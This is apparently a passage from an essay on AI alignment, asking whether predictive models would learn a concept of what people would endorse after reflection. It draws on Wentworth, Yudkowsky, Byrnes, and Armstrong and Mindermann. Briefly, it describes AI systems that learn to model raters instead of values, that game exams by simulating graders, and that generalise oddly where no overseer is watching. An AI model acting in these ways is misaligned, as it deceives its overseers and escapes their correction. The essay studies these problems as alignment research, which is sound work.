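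A reader doubts that the description fits even its best apparent examples. To this reader, many self-described strict utilitarians seem more like a somewhat confused verbal part in conflict with other parts, which it sometimes suppresses. This would be less of a problem for a language model's predictions than for a friend's, since the verbal part does most of the writing. But the model would then learn where people's stated principles are heading, and Ruth has twice sworn off her parents because of hers, each time for less than a week.

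In the discussion under *It is not that human values are particularly stable*, one participant describes people more modestly. He says that humans "sorta-kinda maintain and adjust their values", preserving something of what came before, and that they rationalise so much that their earlier "true values" are never fully clear. He thinks humans have some skill at extending their values to new circumstances, but doubts that without help this skill would reach as far as superintelligence. His description seems about right for everyday experience. It supports a variable for how Ruth's views will shift over the next few years, but gives much less support to one for what she would think after hearing every argument.

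### Whether prediction needs the destination

A predictor can often do well by knowing which way a person is moving, without knowing where she will stop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ruth's willingness to forgive her parents is 20 on a scale from 0 to 100. It would settle at 80 after unlimited reflection, and each year she closes 5 per cent of the remaining gap. Next year she will be at 23. A predictor that has learned only that she gains three points a year will make the same forecast. For the year after, it will forecast 26, and the true value will be 25.85. It fails badly only over long periods. After fifty years its forecast is 170, which is off the scale, and Ruth is at about 75.

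Her early scores are also weak evidence of the endpoint, the settled verdict at which her reflection would stop. If she were heading for 50 and closed 10 per cent of the gap each year, she would again be at 23 next year, and then at 25.7. Nobody could tell the two paths apart by listening to her for two years. After ten years she would be at about 44 on the first path and 40 on the second, and someone still listening might notice the difference.

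A defender can reply that a model learns from millions of people, some of whom have written about their families for decades. By pooling their stories, it could learn how people like Ruth tend to change. However, reflection is only part of what changed the people in those stories. People soften because they have children or because a parent is dying, and they harden because their friends agree with them or because they have retold a grievance so often that they no longer remember it any other way. Training would teach a model to separate these causes only if doing so improved its forecasts. In Bushnaq's example of the cousin, "when they are older and think more about what they want" describes two changes that usually happen together. An AI could have an excellent concept of what the cousin will value at forty without having a separate concept of what the cousin would value after ideal reflection.

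Texts contain some evidence that separates them. Novelists describe characters who see their mistakes, judges explain why they overturned their own rulings, and people tell advice columnists that they wish they had waited. Such passages teach a model that people regard some of their own changes of mind as improvements. But none of them records the verdict of someone who knew all the relevant facts and had heard every side, because no one has ever been in that position. The model therefore has to extrapolate the idealised part of reflective endorsement.

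Bushnaq argues for extrapolating in reply to another reader, who objects that people often profess one set of values and act on another. Bushnaq answers that a good predictor would represent both, because people use their professed values to understand themselves, and this affects what they do even when they don't live up to those values. He adds that people often try to explain what they would like to value if they were more consistent and had thought harder, and that they mostly fail. A predictor could forecast those explanations much more easily if it had a precise representation of the endpoint people were failing to describe. He compares this with predicting students' errors on a maths problem, where it helps to know the correct answer, or the range of valid answers if there are several.

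When a class multiplies 17 by 24, a predictor who knows that the answer is 408 can forecast what the successful students will write. Some of the others will forget that the 2 in 24 stands for 20, add 34 to 68, and write 102. To foresee this mistake, the predictor needs either to know the method as well as the answer, or to have marked the same problem often enough to know which mistakes are common. Knowing the answer is most useful on a new problem, where there are no past mistakes to count.

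The analogy therefore works best for moral questions that people have only begun to discuss, where a predictor cannot rely on familiar opinions. It is weaker in another respect, because many students reach 408 and their teachers confirm it, whereas the data for a model of Ruth contain only her attempts and other people's. The model would have to infer the endpoint from the direction in which those attempts tend to err. If people who argue about family duty are all moving towards the same conclusion, their errors should have a common pattern that the endpoint explains. If they are moving towards different conclusions, or towards none, separate models of the families they grew up in would improve the predictions more.

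### Predicting people without human concepts

Even if Ruth's values were heading somewhere definite, a model might predict her without having any concept of values. In the same thread, Wentworth gives the toy example of an AI that represents the whole world directly as quantum fields. Its model contains people because it simulates the fields that make them up, but it uses no human concepts in its reasoning. To give such an AI a human goal, engineers would have to specify the goal in terms of those fields.

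A commenter objects that an AI this capable could surely work out human concepts when it needed them, for example to pass a physics exam. Wentworth replies that it could pass without them by simulating what would follow from each sound its speaker might make, then making the sounds that led to a pass. People preparing for exams already get advice to choose the answer the graders will mark as correct instead of reading the question literally. Wentworth says he is playing devil's advocate and his median view agrees with the commenter.

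The commenter then proposes a request that closely resembles reflective endorsement, asking the AI to optimise a company in a way "we would accept, after a ton of deliberation". If the AI can predict people's answers to any question, it could predict whether they would call something "the company" or an outcome "acceptable". Another participant replies that this works only while somebody is there to predict. With a person in the room, the AI can forecast sounds of approval from the physics alone, and the person's actual response shows whether the forecast was right. When the AI acts where nobody is watching, "a human would accept this" refers to no actual event. The AI must then rely on whatever it learned in training that happened to match the human's responses. If that is represented in an alien vocabulary, it could extend to new cases in very strange ways.

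An engineer in the thread objects that a model that used quantum fields to predict the next word of a philosopher's book would have to simulate the philosopher and then read the word out of the simulation. Training would give it constant practice at reading human opinions out of its own alien representation, so the skill should be robust. The engineer adds that developers ordinarily choose a model for how well it fits past data, whether or not a human is present, and that worries about deployment are separate from worries about alien concepts. The reply is that a book provides the correct next word to check the model against, but in deployment there may be nothing to check it against, and no experiment can fully reproduce conditions in which the experimenters are absent.

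The engineer's argument is stronger for surface approval, because Ruth can be in the room and a model trained on enough reactions should predict hers well, whatever terms it uses. For reflective endorsement, the other side's worry applies even when she is in the room, because every judgement about what she would endorse is about a Ruth who has spent a year reflecting, and that Ruth is absent. Practice at inferring opinions from simulated philosophers helps only if the model can also simulate that year of reflection.

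Nobody in the discussion thinks that an AI will model the world in quantum fields, which would take an absurd amount of computation. Wentworth's 2020 essay *Alignment By Default* offers evidence that real systems rely on summaries instead. Neural networks of various designs, trained only for prediction on various datasets, develop simple encodings of trees, such as the activity of one neuron or a direction in the activity of a few.

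That answers the extreme case but leaves some intermediate ones. A predictor could use summaries much coarser than quantum fields and still describe people in different terms from those they use for themselves. It might track several thousand habits, moods and social pressures, none of which corresponds to "what a person values". One sceptic suggests that human values may have no simple core, in which case nothing would predict people better than a detailed model of their biases. He also warns that if an AI fitted goals to his behaviour using whichever vocabulary predicted best, it might conclude that he wants to emit carbon dioxide. He suspects that an AI would have to describe his values in a separate vocabulary, one in which human concepts are simple but predictions are worse.

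If he is right, better prediction could make the concept harder to find. A weak model may rely on "she wants to be treated with respect" because it has nothing better, while a stronger one replaces this with more detailed variables that predict Ruth's next message more accurately. Wentworth expects AIs to mostly use concepts that a human could use, even if unfamiliar, except for systems with enough hardware to handle abstractions too large for a human brain. Pressure to predict therefore favours human concepts only up to some unknown level of capability.

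### The things people value and human values themselves

The argument from prediction is stronger for fixed value concepts, though Wentworth's claim about them is qualified. In *Alignment By Default*, he gave roughly a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would develop a simple encoding of human values. He didn't think values were natural in quite the way trees are, because values are properties of objects rather than objects. He expected people to have values roughly as trees have branching patterns, so a good summary of a human would include their values as one component.

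He later said that the essay had explained an important distinction badly. He endorses the claim that the inputs to human values, meaning the things in the world that people care about, are natural abstractions. He said the 70 per cent covered this claim together with the natural abstraction hypothesis itself, and he raised the figure to at least 85 per cent. He is agnostic about whether "human values" are themselves a natural abstraction, mainly because values can differ widely between cultures.

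People from very different countries can argue about how much liberty to give up for safety, and the argument makes sense only because they share the concept of liberty. An AI that learned from their arguments would presumably acquire the concept too. But it would not learn from them how much liberty to trade for safety, because they don't agree on that.

A fixed value concept such as fairness or flourishing falls between an input and a complete set of values. Wentworth's intuition, which he isn't very confident in, is that niceness and cooperation are more likely than "human values" to be natural abstractions. He agrees that the human versions may be specific to an environment made up mainly of human minds. That restriction matters little for a model trained on human text, because the concept of fairness helps to predict what siblings say when they argue, what unions demand and how referees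 defend their decisions. Engineers could reasonably expect a capable model to contain something that corresponds to the concept. They would still have to decide what a planner should do when fairness conflicts with other things the town cares about.

*Alignment By Default* also describes how an AI might come to pursue such a concept without anyone editing it. Engineers first train a model to predict, hoping it will learn a simple encoding of human values, and then train it further on people's ratings. If the encoding is there, the model can score well by using it to guess the ratings. But the ratings are only a proxy for what people value, and the model can score better by representing the rating process itself. The ratings must therefore be good enough to lead the model to human values but too noisy for it to learn how the raters work, and Wentworth says there may be no such level of quality.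 He gives the whole path about a 10 per cent chance of working in the short term, and perhaps half that in the long term.

A model that learns to represent the rating process has learned surface approval. With retargeting, engineers choose the target concept instead of hoping that training selects it. But they can only choose a concept that the model already represents or one that they can build from its existing representations.

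### When a variable is worth storing

Whether a model should represent surface approval, a fixed value concept or reflective endorsement depends on how much each one helps and how much it costs. One way to compare them is by description length. A predictor that gives probability p to what actually comes next pays log2(1/p) bits for it, so better predictions mean a shorter total. The model's own variables add to the total, because something has to specify them. A variable is worth storing when

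(passages it affects) × (bits saved per passage) > (bits needed to specify it)

The savings must be measured against what the model could achieve with the variables it already has. This matters for reflective endorsement because in most passages "what she wants" and "what she would want on reflection" lead to the same prediction. Ruth, for example, wants to recover from her illness, and no amount of thought would change that.

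The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that each variable takes 10,000 bits to specify from scratch and saves an average of 0.01 bits in each passage it affects. That saving is small, equivalent to raising the probability of the right continuation from 50 per cent to about 50.35 per cent. After one million passages, the variable has saved as many bits as it took to specify.

| Variable | Passages affected | Bits saved | Cost in bits | Net saving |
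|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface approval | 1,000,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 9,990,000 |
| Fixed value concept, such as fairness | 50,000,000 | 500,000 | 10,000 | 490,000 |
| Reflective endorsement, learned from scratch | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | −9,000 |
| Reflective endorsement, built from existing concepts | 100,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |

The concept of approval saves a thousand times as many bits in predicting text as it takes to encode, because people react to one another in almost everything they write. Fairness also saves comfortably more bits than it takes. Reflective endorsement saves only a tenth of the bits it takes if the model learns it from scratch. But if the model can build it with 500 bits from concepts it needs anyway, the savings match those 500 bits at 50,000 passages, and the concept is worth having.

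The conclusion for the version learned from scratch is sensitive to the numbers. The bits needed to specify the variable are counted once, while the bits it saves grow with the amount of text, so with ten times as much text the two would be equal. They would also be equal if the variable saved 0.1 bits per passage instead of 0.01, which is possible, since a passage in which someone changes her mind may be hard to predict without it. Almost no change of this kind would alter the result for approval. The order of the candidates would also stay the same, unless people reflect in print far more often than they seem to.

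Training a neural network only roughly approximates this accounting by description length, which also ignores the amount of computation required. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* ties a concept's naturalness to how simply many different efficient representations of the world encode it. By that measure too, a concept scores well if models can build it simply from common parts. But an efficient model must also limit its use of time and memory, and a short specification can take enormous work to evaluate, as with the number of primes below 2^(2^100).

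The dispute therefore depends on whether models can compose reflective endorsement from concepts they already have. English speakers can express it in fifteen words, as "what she would want after thinking about it for a year with the right facts". Choosing each word from a list of about 32,000 takes 15 bits, so the phrase takes 225 bits, well under the invented budget of 500. Someone unfamiliar with philosophy understands the phrase at once, apparently by combining familiar ideas about wanting, learning and time.

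A model that understands the phrase still needs a working account of how people revise their views before it can make the predictions that the savings in the table require. It probably has part of one already. Human writing is full of people hearing a reason and responding to it, so an account of a single step of revision would be useful to the model even without the idea of ideal reflection. The composite would apply that account many times. If each step were right 99 per cent of the time and errors never cancelled, the model would get a chain of 200 steps right only about 13 per cent of the time. Reflection may correct some errors along the way, since Ruth can return to an argument she misjudged in March and judge it better in June. How many steps the composite can predict accurately therefore depends on whether mistakes in simulated reflection fade or accumulate.

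The ease of building the concept from parts also weakens the last step of the argument, from usefulness to convergence. Once the parts are available, a model can build many versions of reflective endorsement, with a month of reflection or ten years, and with or without hearing from Ruth's parents. Picking one out of a thousand takes only about 10 more bits. If several predict equally well, different models may learn different ones. If one predicts best, it is probably the version closest to the reflection people actually do, such as a few bad nights and a talk with a friend. A comment under *Reply To*, the same post as *Contra Steiner* with a different title, makes a similar objection about human values in general, that the concept a model learned would differ from the values people want it to optimise.

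This is less of a problem for retargeting than it sounds, because Wentworth already expected engineers to write the target in the model's internal language instead of finding it ready-made. They could compose it from the model's concepts, specifying the year, the facts and the hearing for Ruth's parents, provided that the model has a concept for each part and that its concept of "endorse" means what theirs does.

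## The objection that the concept depends on the mind that holds it

Yudkowsky's reply to Wentworth, in the comments under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, gives a reason to doubt that a model's concept of endorsement would match the engineers' own. His argument has four premises:

1. An AI's concepts should match human ones best where they serve only to predict the natural world.
2. They should match less well where they concern actions and what a thinker can do with things.
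3. They should match worst where a concept's boundary depends on facts about the thinker's own internals.
4. Human values, corrigibility and CEV all have boundaries of that kind.

If he is right, an AI is least likely to share the concepts that engineers would most like to use as goals. "Mind-dependent" is a clearer name for these concepts than his term, "reflective", because he doesn't mean that anyone reaches them by thinking things over.

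### Easy, appealing and married

Yudkowsky's example of a concept that depends on the mind holding it is "easy to understand". Whether a diagram of a town's drains is easy to understand depends on how much effort the reader needs, and an AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort. It might instead sort diagrams by how well seven different families of methods work on them, or only by whether it can predict the drains at all. He thinks people rarely notice this dependence because they treat the concept's boundary as part of the world, as someone might call a tax form confusing as though the confusion were printed on it. Yudkowsky concedes that "easy to understand" may be general enough for an AI to have a counterpart.

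One participant in the discussion gave "easy to understand" and "appealing" as examples of mind-dependent concepts, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as examples of concepts that are not mind-dependent. A reader disputed "marriage". After a Catholic annulment and a civil divorce, a priest may say that the couple were never married, while this reader would say that they were, because the priest and the reader weigh religion and law differently.

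The dispute mostly disappears once the concept specifies whose judgment counts. Anyone can learn what counts as "married in the eyes of the Church", whatever they think of annulments. One participant treats all the examples this way, by replacing "appealing" with "appealing to this speaker". He believes he could learn what an extraterrestrial species values, or finds easy to understand, without using the mental machinery he uses to examine himself. Reflective endorsement already specifies whose judgment counts, since the person is one of its four inputs. What Ruth would endorse depends on her internals, which are part of the environment for an AI.

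Wentworth relies on the same distinction in his reply, written about eighteen months later for a review of 2024 posts. He finds it obvious that an AI won't use "easy to understand" in its own thinking as a person does. But "easy for a human to understand" may still be a natural concept for any mind that has to predict humans, though he isn't confident of this. He extends the point to many other mind-dependent concepts. Engineers could then use the human version of such a concept for alignment, as long as they don't expect the AI to care about it unprompted.

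Similarly, a cat owner can predict which tin her cat will finish, so she has a concept of what is delicious to the cat, even though she never uses it to choose her own dinner. If somebody rewired her to shop for whatever is delicious to the cat, she could use the concept she already has. Retargeting an AI requires only that it have a concept like this. The engineers would have to be careful to select "what Ruth would endorse" rather than a concept the AI uses to evaluate its own plans, because the model's representations of the two could be similar.

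This seems to me a good answer to the claim that mind-dependent concepts will be missing, but a weaker answer to the claim that they will be inaccurate. The owner learned her concept from foods that shops sell, so she might guess badly about a food that nobody has made. Yudkowsky separately worries that machine learning can't robustly point an AI at any target its builders choose, even if the AI has a suitable concept. He suspects that most of the disagreement is about this. Wentworth doesn't expect ordinary training to do it either, so he puts his hopes in methods such as retargeting.

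### Corrigibility and its content

Wentworth goes further in the case of corrigibility. Yudkowsky identifies it in a heavily mind-dependent way. An AI is to imagine that it is prone to errors and is building another AI, ask how it would want that second AI to behave, and generalise from the answer. Wentworth observes that the second AI's good behaviour would consist of particular actions, which somebody might be able to describe without the imagined exercise, so a mind-dependent definition can identify something that isn't itself mind-dependent.

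Wentworth thinks he and Lorell may have found such a description in the work they published in 2025 on instrumental goals, which an agent pursues only as means to other goals. A planner that divides a job into parts succeeds only if the parts don't wreck one another. For example, the search for a way to keep a building site dry must not flood the school next door or delete the goal of having a school. This restraint looks useful to any planner, human or not, and he suggests that it may simply be corrigibility.

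Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI modelled on the human brain, doubts that this is enough. Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, connects corrigibility with the absence of manipulation, and manipulation with intuitions about free will. People picture a person's will as a cause that has no causes of its own, and they call an action manipulated when they trace it to someone else's will. If the colleague who exposed Ruth's illness also persuaded her that her brother did it, most people would say that her furious message to her brother was the colleague's doing. But Ruth's desires always have causes, including good advice. Byrnes groups Wentworth and Lorell's proposal with attempts to limit an AI's impact, and objects that such a limit can't separate advice from manipulation, because both change what a person is trying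 to do.

Byrnes also expects the concept to make less sense as an AI improves, because the better the AI can model Ruth, the harder it is to justify distinguishing the choices that are truly hers from those her circumstances produced. A defender can answer, as Wentworth did about ease, that the AI can know which influences people would call manipulation without believing in uncaused wills. But if people's concept is confused, a model of it will be confused too, and people may have no consistent answer about whether subtle influence that only a very capable AI could exert counts as manipulation.

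Applying Wentworth's approach to reflective endorsement would mean describing what Ruth would endorse without mentioning her reflection. The obvious way to do this is to list her verdicts, but engineers could write that list only if they already knew how her reflection ends. If corrigibility avoids this difficulty, it does so because many kinds of planners need the same restraint, whereas planners in general don't need Ruth's verdict about her parents.

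The process of reflection looks more promising. Correcting false beliefs, noticing contradictions and hearing the other side help almost any thinker, so an AI could plausibly have concepts of them that don't depend on Ruth. But these steps don't determine how she should weigh her mother's lifts to hospital against her mother's insults.

Even the process of reflection may need a concept of manipulation. Byrnes considers defining counsel as whatever moves a person towards the conclusions that an idealised copy of her would reach, given unlimited time and good conditions, and manipulation as whatever moves her away from them. He thinks the definition is worth considering, but has no idea what training would give an AI such an abstract motive. Retargeting is meant to avoid that problem. But the definition is still circular, because Ruth's year includes long talks with friends, and the specification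 has to exclude friends who manipulate her. We can't define manipulation by her idealised verdict and then use it to define the idealisation. Putting her copy alone in a room would remove the circularity, but it would also remove the conversations that made the year worth having.

### Separating preferences from mistakes

One commenter under Wentworth's post compares people, as a superintelligence would see them, to a thermostat. We can describe a thermostat as wanting its sensor, the room or the whole world to be at 20 degrees. When it breaks, we can say that it has changed its mind or that it would want a repair. Nothing in the device makes one description better than another. The commenter concludes that finding "the human ontology", the set of concepts in which people think, is partly an act of interpretation, and that intelligence alone won't be enough for it.

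Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give this worry a mathematical form. They describe a person by two hidden parts. A reward function R assigns a score to each action in each situation, and so represents what the person wants. A planner p turns those scores into behaviour, and includes all the person's skill, bias and weakness. Behaviour is a policy π, a complete account of what the person would do in every situation. A planner and a reward function fit the person whenever

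p(R) = π

For any policy π and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to π, because a planner can produce π whatever the rewards are.

Ruth's brother, Sam, usually goes home after two drinks. On Fridays, when friends are buying, he orders a third, and on Saturday morning he says he wishes he had stopped at two. All the accounts in this table fit everything he does.

| Account | What Sam wants | How he chooses | What he would do without his mistakes |
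|---|---|---|---|
| Weak will | A clear head | Well, except when friends are buying | Stop at two every night |
| Morning gloom | A long Friday with friends | Well, but a hangover distorts what he says | Have the third drink and not regret it |
| Perfect Sam | To do exactly what he does, complaint included | By taking the highest-scoring action at each moment | Carry on as now |
| Indifferent Sam | Nothing | By a fixed routine that ignores rewards | No answer, since nothing matters to him |
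| Perverse Sam | To avoid exactly what he does | By taking the lowest-scoring action at each moment | Anything except what he does now |
| Weak will reversed | A muddled head | By pursuing the opposite of what he wants, except when friends are buying | Have a third drink every night |

Most people would consider only the weak will and morning gloom accounts of Sam's behavior. The perfect, indifferent and perverse accounts are the degenerate ones in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. In the perverse account, each quiet evening at home is a mistake and the Friday drink is Sam's only success.

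More observation can't settle the matter, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows π perfectly, including what Sam would do in situations he has never met. π also covers speech, so his remark on Saturday is one more action to explain. An ordinary failure to identify rewards is less serious, because if Sam always chose optimally, watching him in enough different environments would reveal his preferences up to details that don't affect their order.

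The AI also can't avoid the problem by hedging. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem showing that, whatever an AI does, some reward function makes its shortfall at least half of the largest possible one. Suppose that pouring Sam a third drink is worth either +1 or −1 to him, and that withholding it is worth the opposite. The wrong choice falls short of the right one by 2, and tossing a coin falls short by 1 on average, whether or not he wants the drink.

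### Why the simplest account is the wrong one

When many theories fit the data, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any account that fits Sam can be turned into his policy with one short instruction that applies the planner to the rewards, so no account can be much simpler than the policy. But each degenerate account can also be built from the policy with a few short instructions. "Perfect Sam", for example, gives a score of 1 to whatever he does and 0 to everything else. The degenerate accounts are therefore among the simplest that fit him.

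Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Sam's policy takes 1,000,000 bits to describe and that each conversion takes 100. A degenerate account then needs at most 1,000,100 bits. If the weak-will account needs another 50,000 bits to specify which of his habits are mistakes and how large each mistake is, its total is 1,050,000. Under the standard form of Occam's razor, each extra bit halves a theory's weight, so the AI would favour the degenerate account by a factor of at least 2^49,900. The reversed account is only two minus signs longer than the weak-will account, so simplicity gives the AI little reason to prefer what Sam wants over its exact opposite.

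Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge two weaknesses in the result. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the right account has the shortest possible program. They exclude such languages as unreasonable, but there is no agreed test of reasonableness. They also have no formal definition of "sensible", so they can't prove that sensible accounts are longer than degenerate ones and instead offer this as a conjecture, supported by examples. In one, people who had just thought about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human preferences has to give the size of such errors, although hardly anyone who makes them knows they exist. The conjecture seems likely to me, and the case of the minus signs doesn't depend on it.

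Their result also bears on the argument that an AI needs people's values to predict what they do. A limited AI may well find Sam's behavior easier to predict if its model includes a variable it labels "Sam wants a clear head." But this doesn't show that the variable represents what Sam wants, because it might equally represent something he avoids, in a model whose other parts reverse its effect.

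### What idealisation needs to know first

Idealising Sam means removing his errors and keeping his values, but the six accounts disagree about which are which. As the last column of the table shows, an AI that accepted the "perfect Sam" account would find nothing to correct, while one that accepted the reversed account would turn him into a drunk.

Reflective endorsement avoids part of this difficulty if the process of reflection is specified. If the process is a year in which Sam hears the facts and talks to his friends, his verdict at the end is a fact about his policy, so an AI that knew the policy could work out the verdict without deciding whether the third drink was a mistake.

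The split returns when somebody chooses the process. Almost everyone would have Sam reflect while sober rather than while drinking in the pub with friends, because they already believe that drink distorts judgement. Someone also has to interpret the verdict, since Sam may say after a year what he thinks his doctor wants to hear. Armstrong and Mindermann mention Rawls's reflective equilibrium among the proposals for finding a person's real preferences, and call all of them underdefined and disputed. Engineers need less of the split if the target is procedural. They can require sobriety without working out how much each bias affects Sam, but they still need some view of what makes judgement worse to choose a process.

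Armstrong and Mindermann regard their result as a reason to add assumptions rather than give up. People judge one another's preferences and mistakes every day, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that didn't come from observation alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. One might be that people's calm, sober judgements of their own conduct usually show what they value. Given that assumption, Sam's regret counts against the perfect, indifferent, perverse and reversed accounts. If he expresses the same regret on Wednesday, when he has no hangover, it also counts against the morning gloom account.

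People's talk about their mistakes could supply many such assumptions. A language model is trained on countless remarks like Sam's, together with friends' replies that he is being too hard on himself, and it predicts them better if it represents what people call a mistake. This doesn't refute the theorem, because talk is behaviour, and the data don't require a model to treat talk as evidence about values. But the model can represent how people separate preferences from errors as a fact about people, and engineers can make the normative assumption themselves by choosing that representation as part of the target. For retargeting, I think this is the best reply to the theorem.

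A model can learn the concept from people only as far as they share a practice of applying it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite experiments on the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people's choices violate the standard theory of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds when they heard an argument. The order of survey questions can also change how people assess their own values. So a model might learn a reliable account of promises made while drunk, which people have discussed for millennia, but learn no account of a bias that nobody has noticed.

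The same problem affects attempts to keep the AI from distorting the person it serves. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann propose that an AI manipulates or overrides someone's preferences when it pushes him towards situations where his behaviour serves those preferences badly. By that definition, a barman who keeps refilling Sam's glass manipulates him under the weak-will account but helps him under the reversed one.

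### Carrying a concept into unfamiliar cases

Even if an AI has learned how people use a value concept in all the cases they discuss, it still has to apply the concept to cases they haven't discussed, and a capable planner will produce many of those. Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, argues that people underestimate this problem. He discusses retargeting alongside his own similar plan from 2023, in which engineers find a concept such as "human flourishing" inside a brain-like AI and make it a very strong desire. He has since become more pessimistic about such plans.

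On his account, a concept is a loose bundle of associations that changes as its owner learns. The associations agree in familiar cases but conflict in unfamiliar ones, as they might if an AI could talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith. A person facing such a case would keep thinking about it, checking each description against her own social instincts, until she knew how she felt. An AI without those instincts might form a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace the confused concept with new ones it had no attachment to, and become indifferent.

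Byrnes thinks people miss the danger because "flourishing" is largely a synonym for "good". When Ruth asks herself whether some strange future would be a flourishing one, she uses all of her moral reasoning, so the concept seems to her to extend smoothly to new cases. The AI has the associations she has formed so far, but not the reactions that would lead her to form new ones. Byrnes has the same concern about "helpfulness", "human values" and "following my instructions".

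New technology makes this worse. To judge a technology, the town has to picture life after adopting it, and the concepts that suit that life may differ from the ones that suit life now. Byrnes considers this a blind spot in some discussions of natural abstractions. One response is to look for a goal so precise that no future could make it ambiguous. He doesn't think this is obviously hopeless, but he knows of no goal that is precise in this way, safe for a powerful AI to pursue single-mindedly, and useful for protecting society from other AIs.

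Reflective endorsement has an advantage here over a fixed concept such as flourishing. When the things usually associated with flourishing no longer occur together, an AI with flourishing as its goal has no particular reason to consult anyone's reactions. If its goal is what Ruth would endorse after a specified year of reflection, her reactions determine the answer by definition, and the AI goes wrong only by forecasting them badly. That risk is still serious, because the AI needs a model of Ruth's moral reactions that works on cases she has never faced. If its concept of endorsement is also only a set of associations from books, it may never attempt the forecast.

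A reader of Byrnes's post replied that the connection may not be missing, since Anthropic's Claude Opus language models already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar moral cases. Their intuitions come from human writing and from further training on a written set of principles. The reader added that people also learn much of their morality from culture and argument, and may be no better at extending it. An ancient Egyptian, for example, would be appalled that nobody worships Ra. Byrnes answered that he may have been thinking about his supposed illusion "kinda wrong".

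He still has this worry about future systems. He attributes the good behaviour of current language models mainly to their imitation of human text, and expects later AIs to rely on imitation much less, or not at all. In a footnote he also discounts their success with science-fiction cases, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. That is fair, but it makes his claim hard to test, since any case people can describe to a model resembles something people have written.

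Another reader guesses that Byrnes's moral judgement of possible futures, after one day of reflection, would be closer to that of Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, than to the one-day judgement of most humans. The guess is untested, and the model could match one thoughtful writer by repeating stored conclusions as easily as by following his reasoning. If the guess is right, it still counts against the view that a mind without human instincts must make blatant mistakes about human values.

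The same reader expects the order to change with longer reflection. He gives a probability of 0.7 that most humans would then end up close together, with the majority nearer to Byrnes than Claude Opus 4 would be. His reason is that people mostly share the innate reactions they use to judge what is good. He also says that letting an AI as poorly aligned as Claude Opus 4 control the future would probably be bad. He and Byrnes therefore both expect human reactions to matter most where reflection goes furthest beyond anything written, which is where a model has the least evidence about those reactions.

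## Whether reflection has a determinate endpoint

A forecast of what Ruth would endorse after reflection can be accurate only if there is something she would endorse. Bushnaq's hopes for learning people's values from human data and Byrnes's doubts about applying those values in unfamiliar cases both concern whether a model could work out what that is, so neither matters much if her reflection has no determinate endpoint.

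Reflection could lack a determinate endpoint in three ways. Ruth's views might never settle. They might settle in a place that depends on the order in which she hears the arguments (path dependence). Or each person might reach the same views by every route, but those views might differ between people. An AI that plans for a town has to deal with this last problem, though an assistant that serves only Ruth can ignore it.

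In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Krister Bykvist describes a case where a person's preferences never settle. Someone deciding whether to marry knows that she will prefer being single if she marries and prefer being married if she stays single. Ruth has behaved a little like this, since her vows to break with her parents never last. She might still reach a stable verdict by noticing the pattern and arranging to see them once a month, but nothing guarantees that stepping back in this way will always produce one.

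### A hidden endpoint and an urn

Suppose again that Ruth's willingness to make peace with her parents moves towards a hidden endpoint, now 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that she closes a fifth of the gap each month. If she starts at 0.20, she moves to 0.32 and then to 0.416. Anyone who knows the rule can recover the endpoint from two successive views:

endpoint = 5 × (later view) − 4 × (earlier view)

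Her first two views give 5 × 0.32 − 4 × 0.20 = 0.8, and her second and third give 5 × 0.416 − 4 × 0.32 = 0.8. An observer can therefore calculate the endpoint from either pair while she is still a long way from it. If she had begun reflecting after a happy weekend at her parents' house, she might have started at 0.95 and fallen to 0.92, and this route also gives 5 × 0.92 − 4 × 0.95 = 0.8. As long as the starting points of the routes are unrelated, the endpoint is the only thing the routes have in common, and an observer can recover it from any of them, so it is a natural latent over the routes.

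In practice, recovering it would be harder. An observer who doesn't know how fast Ruth moves needs three successive views instead of two, and small errors in those views lead to larger errors in the estimated endpoint. An observer who misjudges her second view as 0.34 instead of 0.32 will put the endpoint at 0.9. But these are measurement difficulties, and more data would reduce them.

The second model is a Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. A red ball stands for a thought that favours peace with Ruth's parents, and a blue ball for one that favours distance. Each thought makes similar thoughts more likely, perhaps because she repeats it to a friend who then keeps asking about it. The proportion of red balls represents her view.

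Her view settles in this model too, because the proportion of red balls approaches a limit in every run. But the limit is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the limits of two runs from the same starting urn differ by one third on average. The early draws affect the limit most. A red ball on the first draw makes the expected limit two thirds, and a blue ball makes it one third. After 100 draws, of which 70 were red, the colour of the next ball changes the expected limit by only about 0.01, and the limit will very probably lie between 0.60 and 0.78. Ruth would by then be right to feel that her mind was made up, but she would not know where her view would have settled if another friend had called first.

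Within one run, the urn's limit is a natural latent for the same reason a coin's bias is. Given the limit, the draws are independent of one another, and any long stretch of them reveals it. If someone picks a coin's bias at random between 0 and 1, every sequence of heads and tails has exactly the same probability as the matching sequence of red and blue draws. An observer of a single run therefore can't tell whether the number was there from the start or created by the early draws. To find out, the observer would have to start again and see whether the same number came back, as it would with the same coin, or a new one emerged, as it would with a fresh urn.

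The limit is not a natural latent across runs, because the limit of one run carries no information about the limit of another. The runs share only the urn's starting contents. An observer who didn't know those contents could learn them from many runs, so a learner's summary across runs would describe the starting mixture. For Ruth, it would describe what she is like tonight rather than where reflection would take her.

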